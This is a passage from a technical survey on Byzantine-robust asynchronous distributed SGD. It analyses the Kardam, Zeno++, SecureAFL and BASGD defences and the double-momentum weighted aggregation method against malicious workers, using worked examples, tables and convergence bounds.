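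Damaskinos and colleagues also sketch a second proof. They argue that a method that overcame the theorem could solve a problem of agreement among asynchronous computers, which Fischer and others showed in 1985 to be unsolvable if even one computer may fail. The sketch would need more detail, because the 1985 result covers only procedures that make no random choices, and SGD picks its examples at random.

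Damaskinos and colleagues state the theorem for any distributed SGD method, but their proof works only if the server cannot recognise a harmful direction by itself. The Zeno++ server can do so because it has trusted data. Xie and colleagues prove that Zeno++ converges, even though it limits neither the workers' delays nor the runs of gradients it accepts from one worker. In the two-worker example, a server with data like B's would reject A's gradients at w = 0 however many A sent.

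A server without data thus has to break one of the two conditions, and it has little control over the delays. It can discard late gradients, but that does not make the loyal workers faster, and in the extreme case it leaves the server with only the attacker's gradients. The server can limit the length of a run, as Kardam's frequency filter does. But once a fast worker reaches its limit, the server has to wait for another worker, which is part of the problem that asynchronous training was meant to solve. If the others never reply, training stops.

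### One worker in ten, half of the updates

The theorem describes an extreme case, but an attacker does not need unlimited delays. Suppose there are nine loyal workers of equal speed and one attacker that replies ten times as fast. In the time each loyal worker takes to send one gradient, the server receives nine from them and ten from the attacker. The attacker is 10% of the workers and supplies 10/19, or 53%, of the updates. Its share depends on its speed as follows:

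| Attacker's speed compared with a loyal worker's | Share of workers | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 10% |
| 3 times | 10% | 25% |
| 10 times | 10% | 53% |
| 100 times | 10% | 92% |

An attacker who sends 53% of the gradients can simply reverse them and keep their length normal. If the gradients come from roughly the same model, the average update is 0.47g − 0.53g = −0.06g, which points uphill. Clipping long gradients does not help, because the reversed ones are no longer than the rest. Weighting each gradient by 1/(1 + τ), where τ is its staleness, favours the workers that reply fastest and would raise the attacker's share of the total weight to about 92%.

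Robust aggregation fails for the same reason if the server applies it to whatever arrived last. Of the latest 19 gradients, ten come from the attacker. If they are identical, the median is the attacker's value, even though nine out of ten workers are loyal. A slower attacker can do this for short periods. If it is three times as fast as the others, it supplies only a quarter of the updates, but by sending three gradients in quick succession it can control the median of the latest five. Conditions such as "fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine" therefore guarantee little unless the server also controls how much each worker contributes, for instance by weighting gradients according to how many updates each worker has sent.

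Accidents can also make the share of faulty updates much larger than the share of faulty workers. In a network of mixed machines, the newest computer may be ten times as fast as the oldest ones, and a sign error on that computer alone would reverse 53% of the updates. A bug that makes a worker skip its calculation would also make it unusually fast. If that worker always returned a gradient of zero, more than half of the server's updates would do nothing, although the rest would still move the model in the right direction.

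### Why false names make it worse

False names also let a fast attacker hide its speed. Suppose the attacker that is ten times as fast as the others registers under ten names and uses them in turn. The server then has 19 registered workers, each supplying about 5% of the updates, so none looks unusually fast. The attacker still supplies 53% of the updates, and it holds a majority of the names, so weighting each worker equally would not reduce its influence.

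Sending gradients under different names also defeats the way around the theorem, which is to limit consecutive gradients from one worker. While the loyal workers are slow, an attacker with enough names can supply every update without exceeding the limit. If it poses as a loyal worker, it can also use up that worker's allowance, so the server rejects the real gradients when they arrive.

Zeno++ avoids all of this because it does not use the sender's identity to judge a gradient. Xie and colleagues designed it for anonymous workers. An attacker gains no advantage on the test by using a thousand false names, since each gradient has to agree with v. The attacker can still waste the server's time by sending gradients it must check and reject.

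## Filtering gradients by comparison with earlier ones

A server without trusted data can still compare each worker's gradient with that worker's earlier ones. On a smooth loss, an honest worker's gradient changes gradually as the model moves, so a gradient that jumps when the model has barely moved is suspect. Kardam (Damaskinos et al., 2018) was the first method to use this idea in asynchronous training. It passes each gradient through a Lipschitz filter, which tests how abruptly gradients change, and a frequency filter, which limits how often the server uses gradients from the same workers. It then gives late gradients less weight.

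### The Lipschitz filter

The filter relies on smoothness, which mathematicians also call Lipschitz continuity of the gradient. The server does not know the smoothness constant L, but each worker's last two gradients give an estimate:

ratio = ‖g − g′‖ / ‖w − w′‖

Here g is the worker's newest gradient, g′ is the one before it, and w and w′ are the models on which the worker computed them. In outline, the filter works like this:

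1. The server keeps the latest ratio of each of the m workers.
2. It sorts the ratios and takes as its threshold the value that separates the highest r from the rest. With 10 workers and r = 3, this is the seventh smallest.
3. It rejects a gradient whose ratio is above the threshold.

Take the loss w²/2 again, where the gradient at w is w and the true ratio is 1. Suppose that between a worker's two gradients the model moved from 1 to 0.6:

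| Worker | Gradient at w = 1 | Gradient at w = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, with some sampling noise | 1.02 | 0.58 | 1.1 |
| Sends −10g | −10 | −6 | 10 |
| Sends −g | −1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Always sends −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

If seven loyal workers have ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 and three attackers send −10g, the threshold is 1.2, so the filter accepts all the loyal workers' gradients and rejects all the attackers'.

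If the three attackers always send −5 instead, their ratios are the three smallest. The threshold falls to the fourth smallest loyal ratio, so the server accepts the attackers and rejects three loyal workers. At w = 1, the average accepted gradient is then (4 × 1 − 3 × 5)/7, or about −1.6, so the update moves uphill. A worker whose code has a sign error also passes the filter, because reversing every gradient leaves its ratio unchanged.

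A single bit flip can make the server reject two gradients from an honest worker. If a flipped exponent bit makes one entry enormous, that gradient fails the test. Unless the server deletes the rejected gradient from its record, the next gradient also fails, even though it is correct, because it differs so much from the one before it.

### How many useful gradients remain

Damaskinos and colleagues prove bounds on the share of useful updates, meaning those that come from loyal workers and pass the Lipschitz filter. The share is at most (m − r)/m, which is reached when no workers are Byzantine and the filter unnecessarily rejects r loyal ones. It is at least (m − 2r)/(m − r), which is reached when r attackers keep their ratios tiny, as in the example with −5. For 10 workers and r = 3, the bounds are 70% and 57%.

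The two bounds use different denominators. The theorem defines the share relative to all the updates that reach the server, and the 70% fits this definition. The 57% is four useful gradients out of seven loyal ones. Out of all ten, the share is 40%:

| Byzantine workers out of 10 | Useful share, no attack | Loyal gradients accepted, worst attack | Useful share of all gradients, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
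| 1 | 90% | 89% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | 57% | 40% |

These figures assume that all workers send gradients equally often. By the same figures, a server that assumes three attackers when there are none needlessly discards 30% of its gradients.

### Why fast and slow workers fail the test

Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter will reject workers that are unusually fast or slow, so the loyal gradients it rejects are not a random sample. This happens because the ratio measures the curvature of the loss at the parameters where a worker computes its gradient, and workers running at different speeds use different parameters.

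Suppose the loss has curvature 1 almost everywhere and curvature 4 in one valley. As the model enters the valley, the fastest workers are the first to compute two gradients inside it. Their ratios are 4 while everyone else's are still 1, so the filter rejects up to r of them. When the model leaves the valley, the slowest workers have the highest ratios, because they are the last whose two latest gradients both come from inside it.

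Differences between workers' data have a similar but lasting effect. A loyal worker whose own examples produce a steeply curved loss has a high ratio whatever the model's parameters are. Kardam's proof excludes this case by assuming that every loyal worker's gradient equals, on average, the gradient over the whole dataset, which would not be true of phones that hold different data.

### The frequency filter

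The Lipschitz filter does not stop a worker from sending gradients too often, so the server also keeps a list of the workers that sent the last 2r accepted gradients. When a new gradient passes the Lipschitz filter, the server adds its sender to the list, which then has 2r + 1 entries. If any r workers together account for more than r of these entries, the server rejects the gradient.

If a worker appears twice among 2r + 1 entries, that worker and the next r − 1 most frequent ones account for at least r + 1 entries, so the server rejects the gradient. Any 2r + 1 accepted gradients in a row must therefore come from 2r + 1 different workers. At most r of these workers can be Byzantine, so at least r + 1 are loyal.

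Here is the filter with r = 1 on the timeline from the first section, in which A needs 2 seconds per gradient, B needs 5 and C needs 7. (Three workers are too few for Kardam's proof, but they show the effect.) Every three accepted gradients in a row must come from three different workers:

| Time | Gradient from | Last two accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | A | None | Accepted |
| 4 s | A | A | Rejected |
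| 5 s | B | A | Accepted |
| 6 s | A | A, B | Rejected |
| 7 s | C | A, B | Accepted |
| 8 s | A | B, C | Accepted |

From then on, A and B each have to wait for C between accepted gradients. The server applies three gradients every 7 seconds, the same rate as the synchronous loop. The filter is looser with more workers and a small r, but Damaskinos and colleagues note that it can lead to a randomly shuffled round-robin schedule, in which workers take turns. They leave open whether the filter is too harsh for asynchronous training.

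The frequency filter limits the share of updates a fast attacker can supply. In the earlier example, with nine loyal workers, one attacker ten times as fast supplied 53% of the updates. With r = 1, its share cannot exceed one third. With r = 3, three fast attackers can supply at most 3/7, or 43%. That is still enough to turn the average update uphill if each sends −2g, so the frequency filter must be combined with the Lipschitz filter, which catches enlarged gradients.

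The two filters together can also stop training. If the Lipschitz filter rejects every Byzantine gradient, the 2r + 1 different senders must all be loyal. This requires m − r to be at least 2r + 1, so there must be at least 3r + 1 workers. With exactly 3r + 1 workers, every loyal worker has to take its turn, so training stops if one of them goes offline.

### What the proof guarantees

Kardam's proof requires more than 3r + 1 workers. It shows that the accepted gradients point in a useful direction on average, meaning that their expected inner product with the true gradient is positive. This guarantee holds only while the true gradient is longer than the typical sampling noise in a single worker's gradient.

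The convergence bound has a similar weakness. Some of its terms shrink during training, but it also contains a constant that includes L²D², where D is the distance from the origin beyond which Damaskinos and colleagues assume that the loss slopes down toward the origin. If the loss has its minimum at the origin, smoothness alone implies that ‖∇F(w)‖² is at most L²D² for every model within that distance, trained or not. The bound therefore shows little more than that the model does not diverge. The same paper defines resilience as the gradient shrinking to zero, which is a much stronger condition.

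Dahan and Levy make the same criticism of Kardam and its successors. None of these methods has a guarantee that improves steadily as honest workers contribute more data, and all the guarantees get worse as the model gains parameters, even when no worker is Byzantine.

### The dispute over whether Kardam works

Damaskinos and colleagues call their attack experiments mostly illustrative, because nobody can test every attack. With ten workers, an assumed r of 3 and no attackers, Kardam rejected 27.9% of gradients under one dampening function and 19.6% under another, close to the 30% that theory predicts. When three of the ten workers sent −10g, it rejected all the Byzantine gradients. They did not report how many loyal gradients it rejected in that test, or how accurate the model was.

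Xie and colleagues repeated the attack for their Zeno++ paper, with four or eight malicious workers out of ten. Kardam again rejected all the Byzantine gradients, but also nearly 99% of the loyal ones. The resulting model was worse than one trained only on the server's 2,500 images.

In Yang and Li's test, three of 30 workers sent −10g. They tried three values for the number of Byzantine workers that the server assumes, and training failed with all of them:

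| Assumed r | Different senders required in a row | Loyal gradients rejected by frequency filter | Loyal gradients rejected by Lipschitz filter | Loyal gradients rejected in total | Byzantine gradients rejected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 10% | 41% | 51% | 51% |
| 8 | 17 | 28% | 28% | 57% | 56% |
| 14 | 29 | 85% | 4% | 89% | 89% |

Rejecting the same share of honest and Byzantine gradients leaves the proportion of Byzantine ones unchanged. After filtering, 10% of the accepted gradients were still −10g, just above the 9% at which the average update starts to point uphill.

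#### Does sending frequency explain the difference?

Xie and colleagues attribute Kardam's failure partly to their more general threat model. Kardam requires that any 2r + 1 gradients accepted in a row include at least r + 1 from loyal workers, and its frequency filter enforces this however fast attackers send. Xie and colleagues instead describe the condition as an assumption about received gradients, which they say an attacker can easily break by sending long runs of them.

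The number of attackers is a better explanation. Four of the ten workers were Byzantine, which is more than the third that Kardam can handle, and its filters may then block each other. If the server assumed r = 4, it would need nine different senders in a row. There were only six loyal workers, so if the Lipschitz filter rejected every Byzantine gradient, the server could have accepted at most six gradients in the whole run. This can't fully explain the result, because Kardam did make some progress in the runs with shorter delays. Still, Xie and colleagues tested Kardam outside its limits, so their result is weaker evidence of how it behaves under the conditions for which Damaskinos and colleagues designed it.

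Yang and Li's test with r = 3 was well inside those limits. The attackers were 10% of the workers and sent 10% of the gradients, so they were not flooding the server. Sending frequency explains the last row of their table, where an assumed r of 14 forces 29 of the 30 workers to take turns and the frequency filter rejects 85% of gradients. But it does not explain the first row, where a filter that rejects the highest 3 ratios out of 30 should reject about 10% of gradients and instead rejected 41%.

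The formula itself may be to blame. The outline above uses a single ratio per worker, which is how the proof of the bounds treats the filter. In Damaskinos and colleagues' formal definition, however, the threshold comes from those ratios, while the server computes the ratio of a newly arrived gradient differently:

‖g − g_last‖ / ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖

Here g_last is the gradient used in the last update, which usually came from another worker, and the denominator is the length of that single update. In a worker's own ratio, the denominator covers all the updates since its previous gradient, roughly m of them.

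Sampling noise makes any two gradients differ, however close together the models are. If noise accounts for most of the difference, the two ratios have about the same numerator, and the new gradient's ratio is larger because the model moved less. With 10 workers, it is about 3 times larger if the updates go in random directions and 10 times larger if they all go the same way, so nearly every gradient, loyal or not, would exceed the threshold. Staleness can raise the ratio further, since a gradient that is τ updates late can differ from the current one by LητG, and dividing by one step of length ηG gives a ratio of up to τL.

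This would explain Xie and colleagues' 99% and some of the excess in Yang and Li's first row. Damaskinos and colleagues' rejection rates of 20% to 28% suggest that their own program compared like with like. The equal rates for loyal and Byzantine gradients remain puzzling, because a Byzantine gradient of −10g should stand out under either formula. Yang and Li's counts cover the full training run, so many of the gradients may come from after training had failed, when the comparison meant little.

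Kardam may thus work better than its critics found, but no published test shows it rejecting enlarged gradients while keeping most loyal ones. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) applies the same idea to a setting where some servers may be faulty. Each worker runs a Lipschitz filter on the models it fetches, and because it fetches from the servers in turn, no server can flood it. With 10 servers, 3 of them faulty, a worker accepts about 7 of every 10 models and fetches 13 for every 10 steps it takes. This guarantee also requires that fewer than a third of the servers are faulty.

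### SecureAFL fills in for the silent workers

A gradient that Kardam rejects is simply lost, so false positives slow training directly. In *SecureAFL*, Gao and colleagues reduce this cost by estimating what every worker would send if it replied now. When worker i's gradient arrives at step t, the server does the following:

1. It computes the ratio between the change in worker i's gradient and the change in the model since worker i's previous gradient.
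2. It adds the ratio to a list of all ratios so far, from all workers. The gradient passes if its ratio is at or below the 80th percentile of the list.
3. For each of the other m − 1 workers, it estimates a gradient for the current model.
4. If worker i's gradient passed, the server takes the median of all m vectors, separately for each entry. If not, it takes the median of the m − 1 estimates.
5. It moves the model by −η times the median and sends the new model to worker i.

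The ratio in step 1 always compares a worker with itself, which avoids the mismatch in Kardam's definition. The server does not need to know r and uses no frequency filter.

The estimate in step 3 extends a worker's past behaviour to the current model. If worker k last sent gₖ, computed on the model wᵥ, the estimate is

ĝₖ = gₖ + Hₖ(wₜ − wᵥ)

Hₖ is a matrix that describes how worker k's gradient changes as the model moves, averaged over the path from wᵥ to wₜ. For a model with 270,000 parameters, Hₖ would have about 73 billion entries. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation technique, avoids building it by approximating the product Hₖ(wₜ − wᵥ) from a few recent changes in the model and the matching changes in the gradient. Gao and colleagues use the last three pairs of changes. Worker k has usually sent nothing during those steps, so the gradient changes come partly from the server's own earlier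 estimates.

With one parameter, H is a slope. Suppose a loyal worker with the loss w²/2 sent gradients of 1 at w = 1 and 0.8 at w = 0.8. The slope is 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the estimate at w = 0.5 is 0.8 + 1 × (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.5, which equals the true gradient.

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and trained a classifier of clothing images with 50 workers, 10 of them malicious. The table gives the error rates:

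| Version | No attack | Reversed gradients | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12% | 13% | 18% |
| Average instead of median | 12% | 15% | 35% |
| Filter only, no estimates | 17% | 20% | 90% |
| Estimates and median, no filter | 16% | 19% | 90% |
| Estimates only, ignoring every new gradient | 41% | 66% | 63% |

On its own, the filter fails completely against an attacker that knows the defence, which is consistent with the weakness of Kardam's filter. The last row shows that estimates cannot replace real gradients.

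False positives do much less harm here than in Kardam. When Gao and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 40th percentile, so that the server rejected about 60% of gradients, the error rate without an attack rose only from 12% to 13%. A rejected worker still influences the model through its estimate.

### The convergence bound, term by term

Gao and colleagues prove that if η is at most 1/(4L), then after T updates

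average of ‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ 4Δ/(ηT) + 4C(ζ² + ε² + σ² + L²η²τ_max²G²)

F is the average loss of the loyal workers only, which is the right target. As before, Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. C is a constant that depends on how well the median resists Byzantine values.

| Term | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| 4Δ/(ηT) | The distance the model still has to go | More updates |
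| ζ² | Differences between the loyal workers' data | Nothing the server controls |
| ε² | Errors in the estimated gradients | More frequent real gradients |
| σ² | Sampling noise in the newly arrived gradient | More examples per gradient |
| L²η²τ_max²G² | Staleness of the newly arrived gradient | A smaller learning rate |

The last term is the square of the staleness bound LητG. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, this term and the first one vanish as T grows, but the other three do not. In plain asynchronous SGD without attackers, longer training also removes the effect of the noise, so the lasting σ² is one of the drawbacks of robustness.

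The size of ε matters most, because estimates make up nearly all of the median's inputs. Gao and colleagues measured the estimation error relative to the length of the correct gradient. It averaged 0.81 between steps 200 and 300 and fell to 0.59 by the end. They present this as support for the assumption that the error is bounded, which it is, but these errors are not small. For a similar median, Dahan and Levy derive a constant of (1 + p/(1 − 2p))² when a share p of the input is Byzantine, which is 1.8 for p = 20% and 9 for p = 40%. With C = 1.8 and an error of 0.59, the ε² term alone is about 2.5 times the squared length of a worker's gradient. At that level, the theorem guarantees no progress, although the experiments clearly show some. The bound is probably pessimistic, since errors in different workers' estimates partly cancel.

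The theorem also relies on these assumptions:

- Fewer than (m − 1)/2 workers are Byzantine. With 50 workers, this allows 24.
- No gradient arrives more than τ_max updates late.
- Every estimate for a loyal worker has a mean squared error of at most ε². Even with perfect curvature, an estimate inherits the sampling noise of the old gradient it starts from, so ε² is unlikely to be much smaller than σ². A phone that never returns strains this assumption further, because the server keeps extending the same old gradient.
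- Every vector that enters the median, including the attackers', has a mean squared length of at most G². The algorithm enforces a length limit only on the very first gradient. This gap looks repairable, since a few enormous values cannot drag a median outside the range of the loyal ones.

### When the history belongs to an attacker

The server estimates the gradients of malicious workers in the same way, from whatever they sent before. Here are three workers on the loss w²/2:

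| Worker | Sent at w = 1 | Sent at w = 0.8 | Ratio | Slope | Estimate at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reverses its gradient | −1 | −0.8 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Always sends −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

All three pass the filter, and the server predicts the attacks as accurately as it predicts the loyal gradient. Gao and colleagues say they use a median because the estimates for malicious workers "remain adversarial". An attacker can therefore stop sending after a few messages and still influence every later update.

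The median limits this influence but does not remove it. With 40 loyal workers and ten attackers whose estimates are all very low, the median of the 50 values falls at about the 39th percentile of the loyal values. If the loyal values follow a bell curve, the median shifts by about 0.29 standard deviations, in the same direction at every step.

In one dimension, the filter helps by limiting how far the server can extrapolate an attacker's gradient, because the ratio is the size of the slope. But as the algorithm is written, the server bases its estimates on the latest gradient each worker sent, whether or not that gradient passed the filter. If a worker sent −1,000, that gradient would fail the filter, but −1,000 would still enter the median as an estimate at the next step. If the worker then sent −1,000 again, the second gradient would have a ratio of 0 and would pass.

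The experiments suggest that Gao and colleagues' program also keeps rejected gradients out of the history, which is safer. Without the filter, the adaptive attack raised the error rate from 18% to 90%, and leaving one vector out of 50 for a single step could hardly make such a difference.

Sending more gradients gives an attacker no extra weight in the median, because each worker supplies only one value. But it can distort the list of ratios, which has one entry per gradient. An attacker that sends gradients ten times as fast as each of nine loyal workers supplies 53% of the list. If it keeps its ratios near zero, the top 20% of the list consists entirely of entries from loyal workers, and the server rejects about 42% of their gradients instead of 20%.

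Each of its messages also triggers an update, so the server takes more steps between gradients from loyal workers and depends more on its estimates. Gao and colleagues' tests do not cover this, because their simulated server picks a worker at random at each step. False names are a more serious problem, since a few messages under each name give that name a lasting place in the median.

Storing this history also takes memory. For a network with 140,000 parameters and 50 workers, SecureAFL used 0.456 GB and took 0.03 seconds per step, compared with 0.02 for plain asynchronous SGD. Storage grows with the number of workers and the size of the model. For a model with a billion parameters, three stored gradient changes for each of 50 workers would take 600 GB in 32-bit numbers.

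Gao and colleagues concede that the history also reveals more about each worker's data. They suggest adding secure aggregation if privacy matters more, but this would hide the individual contributions that the server needs, as it would with Sageflow.

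## Buffering and weighting gradients so that they can be compared

SecureAFL estimates the missing gradients. The server can instead wait until it has received gradients from several workers, then combine them by robust aggregation, which limits how far a few extreme values can move the result.

### Robust aggregation on five gradients

Suppose five workers each send a gradient with two entries. Four loyal workers send (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), whose mean is (1.5, 1.5). A Byzantine worker sends (−10, −10). The common rules give these results:

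| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all five gradients | (−0.8, −0.8) |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each entry | (1, 1) |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the largest and smallest value of each entry and averages the rest | (1.33, 1.33) |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all five | (1.21, 1.21) |
| Centred clipping | Starts from the previous step's result, here (1, 1), shortens each gradient's offset from it to at most R, here 1.5, and adds the average offset | (1.19, 1.19) |

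If the Byzantine worker sent (−1,000, −1,000), the mean would fall to about −199 in each entry, and the other four results would not change. The server can also repeat the clipping step, starting each time from the latest result. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* proves that this leads to the geometric median when R is small enough.

All four robust results still lie on the attacker's side of (1.5, 1.5), and the error grows with the spread of the loyal gradients. According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026), if r of the m workers are attackers, no rule can guarantee a squared error below r/(m − 2r) times the loyal gradients' mean squared distance from their average. With 30 workers, that factor is 1/3 for six attackers and 2 for twelve.

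Gradients from workers with different data are more spread out, so a robust rule may discard loyal ones as outliers. González and colleagues therefore include steps in their ByzFL library that make the gradients more alike before the server combines them. One is nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each gradient with the average of the m − r gradients closest to it, counting itself. In the example, all four loyal gradients become (1.5, 1.5) and the Byzantine one becomes (−1.5, −1.5), so the median is exactly right. However, an attacker's gradient that stays close to the loyal ones would enter their averages.

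### How BASGD collects gradients

BASGD, the method of Yang and Li, gives the server B buffers in which to collect gradients:

1. The server numbers the workers and assigns worker s to buffer s mod B. With 30 workers and 15 buffers, workers 0 and 15 share a buffer, workers 1 and 16 share the next, and so on.
2. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the running average in that worker's buffer and immediately sends the worker the current model.
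3. When every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server combines the B averages with a robust rule, takes one step and empties the buffers.
4. If a set time passes without a step, the server empties the buffers, divides the workers that have recently replied evenly among them, and restarts the timer.

The timer keeps training from stopping when all of a buffer's workers go offline. If it is too short, the server keeps throwing away good gradients, and if it is too long, the server wastes time waiting for offline workers. Emptying the buffers when workers are reassigned matters for security, because otherwise a worker could influence both its old buffer and its new one.

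Workers never wait in BASGD, but the server does, so Yang and Li call it asynchronous for the workers and semi-asynchronous for the server. The three workers from the first section, A, B and C, need 2, 5 and 7 seconds per gradient. If A and C share one buffer and B has its own, the server takes a step every 5 seconds, when B reports, instead of every 7 seconds as in the synchronous loop. With a single buffer and no robust rule, BASGD is plain asynchronous SGD. With one buffer per worker, every step needs a gradient from every worker.

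*AFBS* (2025) describes two other semi-asynchronous methods, FedBuff and FedFa, neither of which defends against attackers. FedBuff empties its buffer whenever it is full, while FedFa replaces the oldest update with the newest. Both collect whatever arrives, so one fast attacker could fill most of the buffer. BASGD avoids this by requiring a gradient from every group of workers.

### Why six attackers lose the vote

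With 15 buffers, the median is the eighth-smallest value. Each attacker belongs to one buffer, so six attackers can corrupt at most six buffers, and at least nine stay clean. If all six corrupted averages are extremely low, the eighth-smallest value is the second-smallest clean one. The median always lies within the range of the clean averages. The same holds for seven attackers, but eight could control the median. Yang and Li suggest using 2r + 1 buffers with a median, where r is the number of attackers.

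A fast attacker gains nothing by sending a thousand gradients, because they all go into the same buffer. The attacker can take over the buffer's average, but the vote allows for the loss of that buffer. The attacker also cannot speed up the updates, because the server must wait for the other buffers.

A machine can defeat this protection by using false names. If it sends gradients under eight names that belong to different buffers, it corrupts eight of the 15 buffers and controls the median, even if 29 other workers are honest.

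Buffering also increases the share of values that attackers can corrupt. If 30 workers' gradients are averaged in pairs into 15 buffers, six attackers are 20% of the workers but can corrupt 40% of the buffers. If the corrupted buffers all hold very low values, the median buffer is the second-smallest of the nine clean averages. When loyal gradients follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that average is typically about 0.66σ below the true value. Under the same attack, the median of the 30 separate gradients would be off by only about 0.32σ.

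### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The proof describes a robust rule with two numbers. When no gradient is late, the combined gradient g must satisfy, on average,

⟨∇F(w), g⟩ ≥ ‖∇F(w)‖² − A₁ and ‖g‖² ≤ A₂²

These are the two quantities in the one-step bound. A₁ is the progress that the rule may lose because its result is biased, and A₂ limits the length of the step. Substituting them into the bound shows that each step lowers the loss on average by at least

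η(‖∇F(w)‖² − A₁) − (Lη²/2)A₂²

Over T steps the loss can fall by at most its initial gap Δ to the lowest possible value. Adding up the steps and setting η = 1/√(LT) gives

average of ‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ √(L/T)·(Δ + A₂²/2) + A₁

Late gradients add to the first part. Yang and Li prove that, up to a constant factor c on everything except A₁,

average of ‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ c·√(L/T)·(Δ + A₂² + τ_max·G·A₂·√r) + A₁

plus a delay term that shrinks faster, like 1/T^1.5. G is the greatest length of the true gradient, and τ_max is the longest delay that the theorem tolerates.

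The first part shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√T, but A₁ does not shrink however long training continues. On the loss w²/2, for example, six attackers who keep pushing the median down by 0.66σ make the model settle at w = 0.66σ.

The theorem does not give the size of A₁. Yang and Li show that it is at most G² under a mild condition, but their assumptions already imply that ‖∇F(w)‖² never exceeds G². The more useful result is that a rule that works in synchronous training also works in BASGD, with the same leftover error.

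Workers whose delay exceeds τ_max also count toward r. A median over 15 buffers tolerates seven unreliable ones, so with six attackers the server can tolerate only one worker that slow.

### How BASGD performed

Yang and Li trained the image classifier ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 30 workers, each with its own GPU and an artificial random delay. They used 10 buffers against three attackers and 15 buffers against six. They also trained a small language model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, with three attackers and 15 buffers. The attackers used random disturbance, the −10g attack, Fall of Empires or A Little Is Enough.

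Without attackers, plain asynchronous SGD was the most accurate, and BASGD lost more accuracy the more buffers it had. BASGD still trained well under both random disturbance and −10g, while Kardam lost much of its accuracy even under random disturbance. Against the omniscient attacks, BASGDm, the version with momentum, did best in all but one image test. With three attackers out of 30 using A Little Is Enough, all methods did about equally well. The attack was weak in that setting because its formula allows a shift of only 0.05σ.

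In the language task, BASGD with the trimmed mean and no momentum did slightly worse than Kardam under the omniscient attacks. BASGDm, which adds momentum, beat Kardam with every aggregation rule.

The running times for 160 passes through the images, with 10 buffers for BASGDm, were:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous SGD | 1,172 |
| BASGDm, trimmed mean | 1,191 |
| BASGDm, geometric median | 1,287 |
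| BASGDm, centred clipping | 1,289 |
| Kardam | 1,522–1,535 |

Robust aggregation therefore added between 2% and 10% to the time needed to process the same data. This doesn't measure the time needed to reach the same accuracy. With 10 buffers, the server makes at most one update for every ten gradients, so it takes far fewer steps on the same data.

### Why momentum helps against omniscient attacks

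In BASGDm, each worker keeps a running average u of its own gradients and sends that to the server:

u ← μu + (1 − μ)g

The server works as before. With μ = 0.9, the sampling noise in u has a standard deviation of √((1 − μ)/(1 + μ)) ≈ 0.23 times that of a single gradient, if the model barely moves in the meantime. The average gradient keeps its full length.

Both omniscient attacks rely on the noise being large compared with the gradient. In the earlier example of A Little Is Enough, six attackers added a shift about twice as long as the true gradient. With momentum, the shift is only about half as long as the gradient, so it can no longer reverse the update. Fall of Empires provably reverses the median of 25 workers when the gradient is smaller than about 0.29σ per entry, and momentum lowers this threshold to about 0.07σ.

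The workers have to average their gradients over time before the server combines them. If the server instead averaged the combined gradients, the attackers' shift would remain, because it points the same way at every step.

Momentum makes the information older. With μ = 0.9, the gradients in u are on average nine of the worker's own steps old. If 30 equally fast workers each contribute about one gradient per BASGD update, that age is about nine updates. In plain asynchronous SGD, which updates the model after every gradient, it would be about 270. Buffering therefore makes momentum more practical.

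### Weighting workers by their updates

In Dahan and Levy's method, the server still updates the model each time a vector arrives. It stores the latest vector from each worker and counts how many updates that worker has sent. It then combines the stored vectors with a robust rule that weights each worker by its count. For a weighted median, the server sorts the values and adds up their weights in order, then takes the value at which the sum passes half of the total.

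Suppose two fast loyal workers have sent 40 updates each and three slow Byzantine workers have sent five each. The attackers control an ordinary median of the five workers' vectors because they are the majority. If each vector is weighted by its worker's number of updates, they have only 15 of 95 votes, or 16%, and no longer control the median. The weights also help a fast attacker. The attacker that supplied 53% of the updates in an earlier example would control the weighted median, although it would not control an ordinary one. The method therefore requires that Byzantine workers send less than half of all updates.

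#### Using each worker's whole history

The weights make sense because of a technique called double momentum, which makes a worker's vector more accurate with every update. On each new example z, the worker computes two gradients, one at the current model x and one at the model x′ it used last time. If this is its s-th update, it sends

d = ∇f(x; z) + (1 − 1/s)·(d′ − ∇f(x′; z))

where d′ is the vector it sent before. The second gradient brings the old vector up to date. Take a loss whose gradient on example z is x + z, where z is noise with mean zero. The worker first sends x₁ + z₁. Its second vector works out to x₂ + (z₁ + z₂)/2, which is the gradient at the new model with the average of both noises. After s updates, the variance of the noise has fallen by a factor of s. A worker that has sent 40 updates therefore deserves more weight than one that has sent five.

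The other half of the technique is to compute gradients at a weighted average of all the models so far. This average moves less and less as training continues, so old gradients stay useful. The technique doubles each worker's computation and requires the server to store a vector per worker.

#### The rate

The server can reduce the remaining error by averaging only the vectors closest to the robust result. It sorts the vectors by their distance from that result and keeps the closest ones until they hold a share 1 − p of the total weight, where p is the assumed share of Byzantine updates. In the five-gradient example, with equal weights and p = 20%, the server starts from the median (1, 1), discards (−10, −10) and averages the other four to get (1.5, 1.5), the exact mean of the loyal gradients.

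For a convex loss, which has a single valley, Dahan and Levy prove that after T updates the expected gap to the lowest loss is at most a constant times

(G₀D + LD²·τ̄·√(1 + c))/T + Dσ̃·√(1 + cm)/√T

D is the width of the region the model must stay in, and G₀ is the length of the gradient at the best model in that region. τ̄ is the longest current delay, averaged over all steps. σ̃ measures the sampling noise and grows when a worker's delays vary. c describes the robust rule, and with the trimming step it is roughly proportional to p when p is at most a third.

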